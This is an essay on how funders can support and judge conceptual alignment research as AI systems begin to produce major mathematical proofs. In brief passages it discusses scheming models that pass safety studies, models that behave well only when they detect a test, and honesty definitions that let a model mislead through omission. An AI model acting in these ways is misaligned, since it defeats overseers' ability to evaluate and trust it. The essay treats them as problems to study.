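Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could give an unfinished agenda to AIs capable of research and ask them to complete it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this matters most for subjects like agent foundations, which humans might need decades to make practical.

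Several readers of the post were less convinced. One, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on present systems or policy. He also worried that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work remains relevant.

Another reader, Nikola Jurkovic, pointed out that AI systems doing research will finish an agenda only if somebody tells them to, and thought that person would usually be the head of an AI company. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, replied that companies sell access to their best models, so outsiders could use them to do the work. Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their strongest models.

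Evidence from 2026 partly supports the doubters. Unreleased models produced some of the year's most important proofs, and Resolution expects the best models to stay out of general use for significant periods. A theorist who leaves a problem for AI to finish may therefore have to negotiate for access to a capable enough model.

### The AI proofs of 2026

When Nesov wrote his post, no AI system was known to have finished a major piece of theory. By the end of 2026 there were many examples. OpenAI's result of 20 May was a counterexample to a geometric conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no fast method exists. Aaronson (2026) writes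 in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) reports that in November an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

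Anthropic's model Claude then settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude found the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on a related but easier question. In 2013 two specialists announced the opposite answer, but withdrew their paper after someone found a gap a few days later.

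These results suggest that AI assistance could improve a long programme's chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives. If a ten-year programme spends four years finding the right question, as ARC did, and six years answering it, then cutting the six years to one shortens the programme to five years, four of them spent finding the question. If advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, the programme's chance of finishing in time rises from 6% to 24%.

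### Why stating the problem may stay slow

People had stated all of these problems exactly before AI solved them. An exact statement lets a computer check the answer, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and throw away the failures. If one attempt in a thousand is right, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. If a human reviewer replaced the checker and wrongly accepted 1% of the bad attempts, about 50 wrong answers and five right ones would get through, even if the reviewer never rejected a good one.

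No proof checker can verify that a definition is the right one. In the invariant subspace problem, for example, mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer was no for Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. If someone had written the formal statement for Banach spaces instead, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something already known. According to Anthropic's own files, no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditors unpacked the formal definitions and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces.

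The auditors could do this because a Hilbert space has an agreed definition, which an honest AI system does not. Suppose a company defined an honest system as one that never states a falsehood, and an AI proved that the company's model met the definition. Even if the proof were correct, the model could still mislead people by leaving things out.

AI may get better at this too. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new kind of code, so AI can already create useful concepts when there is a fixed theorem to test them against. Resolution's founders wrote in June that models did not yet have the research judgment of the best humans, but that anyone who believes in AGI must expect them to acquire it. It is unclear whether they will do so before companies need the definitions from alignment theory.

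### Whether theory makes automated research safer to trust

Resolution wants AI to do much of its research, and argues that theory helps separate real progress from apparent progress because a false idea would have to pass both a theoretical check and an experiment to be accepted. The founders say a proof is worth a thousand experiments and even a rough proof is worth hundreds, but they offer no evidence for these figures.

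A month before Resolution's launch, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI can also make mistakes that no human would make, and copies of one model will share blind spots. Other sciences eventually correct such errors when a later test fails, but in alignment that test could be the release of a misaligned system.

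They are especially concerned about studies that share a hidden assumption. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). A safe model would pass each of ten studies, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. Then the chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is about 17%.

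Resolution disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than this suggests. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the warning, and its launch post cites the warning and says that automation may not work in time. Both groups think that people can check a theorem's proof, but that deciding what the theorem implies about a real system takes judgment.

Theory can make automated research easier to check by replacing hundreds of overlapping experiments with one argument whose assumptions are written down. Bowkis and colleagues agree that an assessment is easier to put together when it rests on fewer pieces of evidence. But someone still has to decide whether the assumptions hold. Resolution's founders accept this, because their theories will be simplified and even a formal proof will need experiments to support it. Automated research backed by theory is therefore still not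 safe to accept without human judgment.

The paper also gives a strong reason to fund some theoretical research even if advanced AI comes soon. It identifies two main ways to train AI for research that people can't reliably check. Developers could train it on easier tasks and predict how its behaviour will carry over, which requires a better theory of generalisation. Or they could break hard judgments into easier ones, as debate does, but existing debate protocols can't properly combine correlated evidence. Developers need progress on at least one of these problems before they can safely hand over the rest of alignment research, so neither is a good problem to leave to AI. This argument for urgency applies less strongly to agent foundations.

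### What this changes in a grant

A long funding commitment costs less than it appears to if advanced AI comes early. Suppose a funder promises a theorist ten years of salary, paid annually, but may stop once AI can do the work better. If the chance of AI reaching that point is 25% each year, the funder pays for 3.8 years on average. The theorist gets enough security to start on a slow problem, and the unspent money can fund AI to continue the work and people to check it. The agreement should specify who decides whether AI can do the work better, or the theorist won't feel secure.

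The funder should also ask what the theorist could hand over after two or three years. Even without a positive result, a precise open problem, with examples that any solution must handle and an account of failed attempts, would be enough for another person or an AI system to continue the work.

Many theorists used to need little more than a salary, but those who use AI in their research now also need a computing budget. A $100,000 grant that covers one person's living costs leaves nothing for computing. Jurkovic suggests delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. A funder could follow this advice by setting aside computing money for the theorist to draw on when the models become good enough, even if that is in the grant's third year. For small groups, the funder may also have to arrange access to models that companies don't sell.

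As proofs become easier to produce, more funding should go to people who are good at stating problems. Records of how they do it would also help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI the notes, drafts and code from a finished research project and testing whether it can continue the work as well as the humans did. Researchers rarely publish the definitions they tried and rejected. A grant could pay for a few days a year to write them up, which would give developers a way to test AI on the part of the work that is hardest to check.

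## How a funder can judge conceptual research

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, a funder learns less from a theorist's proof. It helps to ask separately whether a piece of work is correct, deep, and would matter for alignment. Deep work explains more than the case it started from, so others can apply it to their own problems. Work matters for alignment if someone who builds or checks an AI system would act differently because of it. Logical induction, for example, is correct and arguably deep, but no company has yet built or checked a system differently because of it.

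### What a proof checker settles

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to referee by hand. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched a statement experts had already vetted, and several separate checkers then accepted the proof.

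A new theorem in alignment would have no vetted statement to match. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, shows how easily a Lean statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version is false, because Lean treats zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A funder should therefore pay someone who knows Lean to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually much less work than refereeing the proof.

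The checker also doesn't verify the explanation that accompanies a theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean theorem. But a funder of conceptual research is paying largely for the explanation, so someone still has to read it.

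The main risk in funding theory is that a result will be shallow or irrelevant to alignment, not that it will be wrong. Suppose a proposed theorem has a 95% chance of being correct, a correct theorem has a 30% chance of being deep, and a deep one has a 20% chance of mattering for alignment. The chance of all three is 5.7%. Removing every error would raise it only to 6%, whereas choosing topics twice as likely to matter would raise it to 11.4%.

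### Depth and relevance

Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but do not yet know what they can learn from it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call it a proof, because they think a proof must give people insight that they can share. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and describe OpenAI's October release as pollution. They argue, as they first did in 1979, that a theorem becomes valuable to mathematics when people read, criticise and generalise it, and that human attention is the scarce resource.

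This undervalues the new proofs, because a true answer to a famous question is worth having even if the explanation comes later. But DeMillo and Lipton are right about attention, and a funder with only a few staff has little of it.

The difficulty of a proof is a poor guide to the depth of the result. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis counts among his best results a theorem whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, and he found the preliminaries even easier. A reviewer looking for hard proofs would have overlooked this theorem.

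People who have worked on a problem for a long time often recognise a deep result at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote that he felt the importance of OpenAI's summer results "in my bones", having spent a couple of years on one of the problems as a student. He also admitted that he had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, until it was refuted. Even an excellent judge may not be able to recognise deep work outside their own field.

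Work that a mathematician considers deep may still be irrelevant to alignment, so the funder can ask the researcher to write out each step from the hoped-for result to a decision that a developer would make, and to mark the weakest one. In singular learning theory, a change in λ may indicate that a network has reorganised itself, and a developer might then inspect the network or change its training. The step from the change in λ to the developer's response is weak because λ does not show which computation has changed. An applicant who volunteers such a weakness has probably thought more about relevance than one who can't find any.

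### Signs of progress before any payoff

One early sign of good conceptual research is that the researcher has made a vague question precise. Such work is becoming a larger part of a theorist's contribution. For example, AI agents found the constructions and proofs in the mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), while the human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions.

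A researcher can make a question precise by dropping the hard part. For example, a definition of honesty might forbid false statements but allow misleading omissions. The funder can guard against this by agreeing with the researcher on difficult test cases before the researcher proposes a definition.

Refuting a conjecture is progress too, if people believed it and had plans that depended on it. The counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture also gave human mathematicians a starting point, and they substantially improved on it within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. A refutation matters less if nobody believed the conjecture, or if a small change to its wording would rescue it. Now that AI can refute precise conjectures, a funder should ask what the researcher expects to believe instead.

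A third kind of evidence is an independent expert changing their mind. The reviews of MIRI showed how much one enthusiastic reader can influence a funder's decision. The funder should decide whom to ask before asking anyone, record the refusals and lukewarm answers, and find out what persuaded any enthusiastic reader. "This lets me prove something I was stuck on" is better evidence than general admiration. But an expert in probability can say that about a theorem without knowing whether it is relevant to AI.

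Reuse by other groups is harder to fake than praise because it takes them time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, builds on debate theory, as does *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by another team. Yet a Coefficient Giving grant supported one author of the second paper, and the Australian institute helps fund the Alignment Project, which supports related work. When the same circle of funders pays for both the original and the follow-up, reuse may partly reflect those funders' preferences. It is useful to check whether the later paper's result would fail without the earlier work or whether the paper merely mentions it.

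Researchers can also write down predictions before they run an experiment. A prediction counts only if someone with a different view would have predicted a different result. If an outcome has an 80% chance under one theory and a 30% chance under its rivals, observing it multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by about 2.7. If the chance under the rivals is 75%, the odds are multiplied by less than 1.1. A researcher who makes 20 predictions and reports the three best has shown very little, so the funder needs a dated copy of the whole list.

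Measurable milestones, such as ARC's attempt to beat sampling, let outsiders see progress without understanding every step. But researchers may start working toward the milestone rather than the question behind it, or adjust the test until their method passes. Changing a test may be reasonable, but researchers should keep the old score on record beside the new one.

Paper counts are now almost worthless as a measure of quality. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result in the October release of 722 papers. At three hours a paper, a single model running nonstop could produce all 722 in about 90 days. Citations were already a weak measure in a field of a few dozen people, and AI can write the citing papers too. A funder might use citations to find work worth reading, but not to judge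 how good it is.

### Hits-based giving and the excuse it offers

Even a funder who reads all these signs well will mostly fund projects that fail. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, committed the organization to "hits-based giving", which accepts that most grants may achieve nothing, as long as a few large successes make up for the rest.

Suppose a fund divides $10 million into 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of producing something worth $50 million to the field and a 95% chance of producing nothing. On average, one grant succeeds, so the portfolio's expected value is $50 million. Twenty safe grants, each certain to produce $1 million of value, would produce $20 million. The risky portfolio is worth much more on average, but there is a 36% chance that none of its grants succeed.

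That gives the fund an excuse for failure. A funder with poor judgement, whose grants each have only a 1% chance of a hit, would have no hits in 20 grants 82% of the time, and could also say it was making bold bets. An observer who initially thought good and poor judgement equally likely should put the chance of poor judgement at only 70% after 20 failures, but at 98% after 100. Enough failures can therefore give strong evidence that a hits-based funder has poor judgement, but in conceptual research, making 100 grants and waiting for their results could take decades.

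Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed counting the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out the study. Before making the grants, the funder has to define a hit and estimate how many to expect. Otherwise the count won't mean much, because people will remember mainly the successes. Hazell repeats the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme with five fellows, which became MATS and now trains around 100 people at a time. It was evidently a very good grant, but one example can't show how many similar grants achieved nothing.

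The hits argument is a better excuse for bad results than for careless decisions. A funder can still ask whether the grantmaker understood the main objection, consulted someone who disagreed, and wrote down what would count as failure. The funder can check this from records that exist on the day of the grant, without waiting ten years.

### Generalists, panels and hired evaluators

Generalist grantmakers currently make most of these decisions. By Hazell's account of the job, they are useful because they judge people as well as plans, help applicants improve their proposals, and argue for good ones before senior colleagues who have no time to investigate. But the job favours breadth over depth, and he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough wait too long or be rejected because the staff had no time to evaluate them properly.

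Limited expertise also shapes what research funders invite. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research, and acknowledged that the list leans towards areas its evaluators know. Its staff do consult others, though. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, they gather views from many external people when writing such a call.

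Critics want AI safety funders to work more like older foundations, which often publish their criteria, assign points to each, ask independent judges to score applications, and explain decisions to applicants. The critics mainly worry that a grantmaker who relies on an overall impression can favour familiar people and subjects without noticing. In most charitable work, results would eventually expose this bias, but AI safety grants rarely produce results clear enough for that. Written scores would at least let someone compare decisions.

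Defenders of informal judgement answer that applicants will chase whatever earns points. Critics reply that if counting meetings encourages pointless meetings, a funder can score their quality as well. That is fair for work with many visible parts, but it works less well for a definition, because scoring a definition's quality requires the judgement that the points were supposed to replace. Using a panel has other problems, since reviewers penalise novelty and specialists who are not applicants are scarce. Fixed criteria can also count against open-ended work, as UK AISI's may have done in the Alignment Project.

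The funder could ask different people to answer different questions. A Lean specialist can check the statement of a theorem. Mathematicians or philosophers from outside alignment can judge depth, and they have fewer friends in the field whom they might favour. To judge relevance, the funder needs alignment researchers from more than one school and someone who trains large models. One grantmaker should then decide, and should record a score and a reason for each question in the rubric, even when overruling the advisers. Later grantmakers can use these records to see whose judgements turned out to be right.

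Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors, instead pays independent evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate to them. Donors can consult records of the evaluators' past recommendations. This arrangement should bring in people who know small projects well. In theoretical research, however, an evaluator may need a decade to build an informative record, and the fee depends on how much money the evaluator attracts, whether or not the recommendations turn out to be right.

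### Prizes and payment after results

A funder can avoid much of this forecasting by paying only for finished work. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes, set up in 2000 for seven famous problems, are the best-known case. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Clay pays only after a solution has been published, undergone at least two years of public scrutiny and gained general acceptance.

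Someone with a 20% chance of winning a $1 million prize after five years of work can expect an average of $40,000 a year, but they have an 80% chance of receiving nothing, and even if they win they may have to live for seven years without the money. A tenured professor or an AI company's employee can afford to try, but an independent theorist paying rent can't unless somebody lends them a salary against the prize. Prizes therefore suit people who already have money to live on, and are a poor way to bring anyone else into the field.

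Prizes may be good value for a precisely stated problem in alignment, such as proving that no debate protocol can work without the stability condition. A proof checker could do most of the judging. But the winner would quite likely be whoever had access to the strongest model, and the prize would not reward the person who had spent years finding the right problem.

A funder could also pay for conceptual research retrospectively. It might promise to look back in 2032 and reward the alignment theory that had proved most useful, without naming the problem in advance. It could divide the money among those who stated a question, those who answered it and those who made the answer understandable. Ordinary academic credit divides recognition badly among these people. Bessis once announced a theorem in a single remark on a slide, hoping that someone younger would write it up. He now thinks that claiming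 the result removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

The promise depends on the funder still existing in 2032, and the judges would still have to decide which work had been useful. A simpler way to reward past work is to fund the researcher's future time. A theorist who produced something valuable on a small grant could receive five years of salary without having to justify the next project in detail.

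### What two funders ask of theory proposals

In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving wanted theoretical work on how networks generalise to use assumptions that hold up in realistic cases. It also wanted researchers to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims, and preferred that they run experiments early, starting with small models. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder expected to answer within two weeks. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and single projects would usually last six months to two years.

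Coefficient Giving was much warier of research on agency, which covers how to identify agents and how an AI system might represent its goals separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects. Coefficient Giving wrote that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It advised anyone with another option to apply in a different category. It gave the same warning about entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, but expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for them.

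Schmidt Sciences ran its 2026 call more like a conventional foundation. Staff and external reviewers considered fit with the research agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team and the cost. Awards could last one to three years and came in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences said that weak proposals often had vague methods, such as "we will explore…", or failed to explain what people would learn if the project didn't succeed.

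Neither call suited a theorist who needed five years to find the right concept. Coefficient Giving's candour is useful to applicants, but a funder that can't judge proposals in a subject could hire advisers who can. Schmidt Sciences' dislike of "we will explore" would exclude much honest conceptual work, because exploring is what the researcher proposes to do. But it also asks what a failure would teach, which is an excellent question that researchers can answer without promising a result.

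### A worked case: five years to define "goal"

A researcher might ask for $150,000 a year for five years to find a definition of "goal" that applies to AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, already has a working definition. It uses "goal" to mean what a system reliably steers towards across contexts, as revealed when conditions change or the system comes under pressure. The agenda also includes the question of when "goal" is the right idea for predicting behaviour at all, since a model may only be following habits or playing a role.

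At the start, the funder should ask where the working definition fails and which cases a better one must handle. The researcher's list might begin like this:

| System | What the definition should settle |
|---|---|
| A thermostat | Whether it has a goal, and if so, what lacks one |
| A maze-running network that always found cheese in the top right corner during training | Whether it seeks the cheese or the corner |
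| A chatbot playing a villain | Whether the villain's aims belong to the model |
| A model that behaves well only when it detects a test | What it pursues in both situations |

The funder should also ask what someone could do with a good definition. For example, they might be able to predict a model's behaviour in a new setting from fewer observations than they would need with a simple record of its past behaviour. The funder should then ask what people would learn if the work failed. The researcher should name a few people able to judge the work, including one who expects it to fail. The funder should write down its own forecast, say a 10% chance of a definition that others adopt and a 30% chance of a useful negative result, and put it away.

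At year two, the funder should ask which definitions the researcher has rejected and which case defeated each. For example, the researcher might first have defined a system's goal as whichever outcome best predicts its actions. This fails in the original mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner, because cheese and corner predict the actions equally well. The researcher might then have defined the goal as the target represented inside the network, but found that some networks reached the cheese through a bundle of habits and represented no target. The researcher now suspects that "goal" covers two different things. Nobody outside the project could use this yet, but it would be good progress for two years. It would be worth more than three papers proving theorems about the first definition with the cheese always in the corner, although the papers would look better on a CV.

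At this stage, the researcher could inspect ten trained networks and predict which would head for the cheese and which for the corner once someone moved the cheese. If the two were equally likely, guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Success would show that the idea can be used to make predictions, though mazes are very different from language models.

The funder should decide on renewal at the end of year four, so that a researcher who is refused has a year to find other work. By then it can test whether others can apply the definition without its author's help. Two outside researchers could each apply it to the same ten unfamiliar systems. If they disagree about half of them, the definition still depends on judgment that its author hasn't written down. If they agree, the funder can ask whether anyone has used the definition to predict something surprising about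 a real language model, and whether a developer would test models differently because of it. A precise definition that passes might benefit more from a team, or an AI system working on its open problems, than from another five years of one person's thought.

The lack of a theorem would not justify stopping at year two. A funder would have better reason to stop if the researcher could not name anything that had changed their mind, had dropped the awkward cases from the original list without explanation, or had met every counterexample by adding an exception until the definition was just a list of cases.

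The funder needs to be fairly sure before acting on such signs. Suppose half of these projects are hopeless by year two, the funder can spot 60% of the hopeless ones, and it pays a further year's salary to anyone whose project it stops. Stopping a project then saves $300,000 of the $750,000. If the funder also mistakenly stops more than 15% of the promising projects, it will get fewer successes per dollar than if it had let every project run.

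The researcher might also conclude, with good arguments, that "goal" is the wrong concept for predicting what AI systems will do. The funder should then stop funding the search for a definition and pay for the time to write up the failed definitions and the counterexamples to them, so that the next researcher doesn't have to start over.
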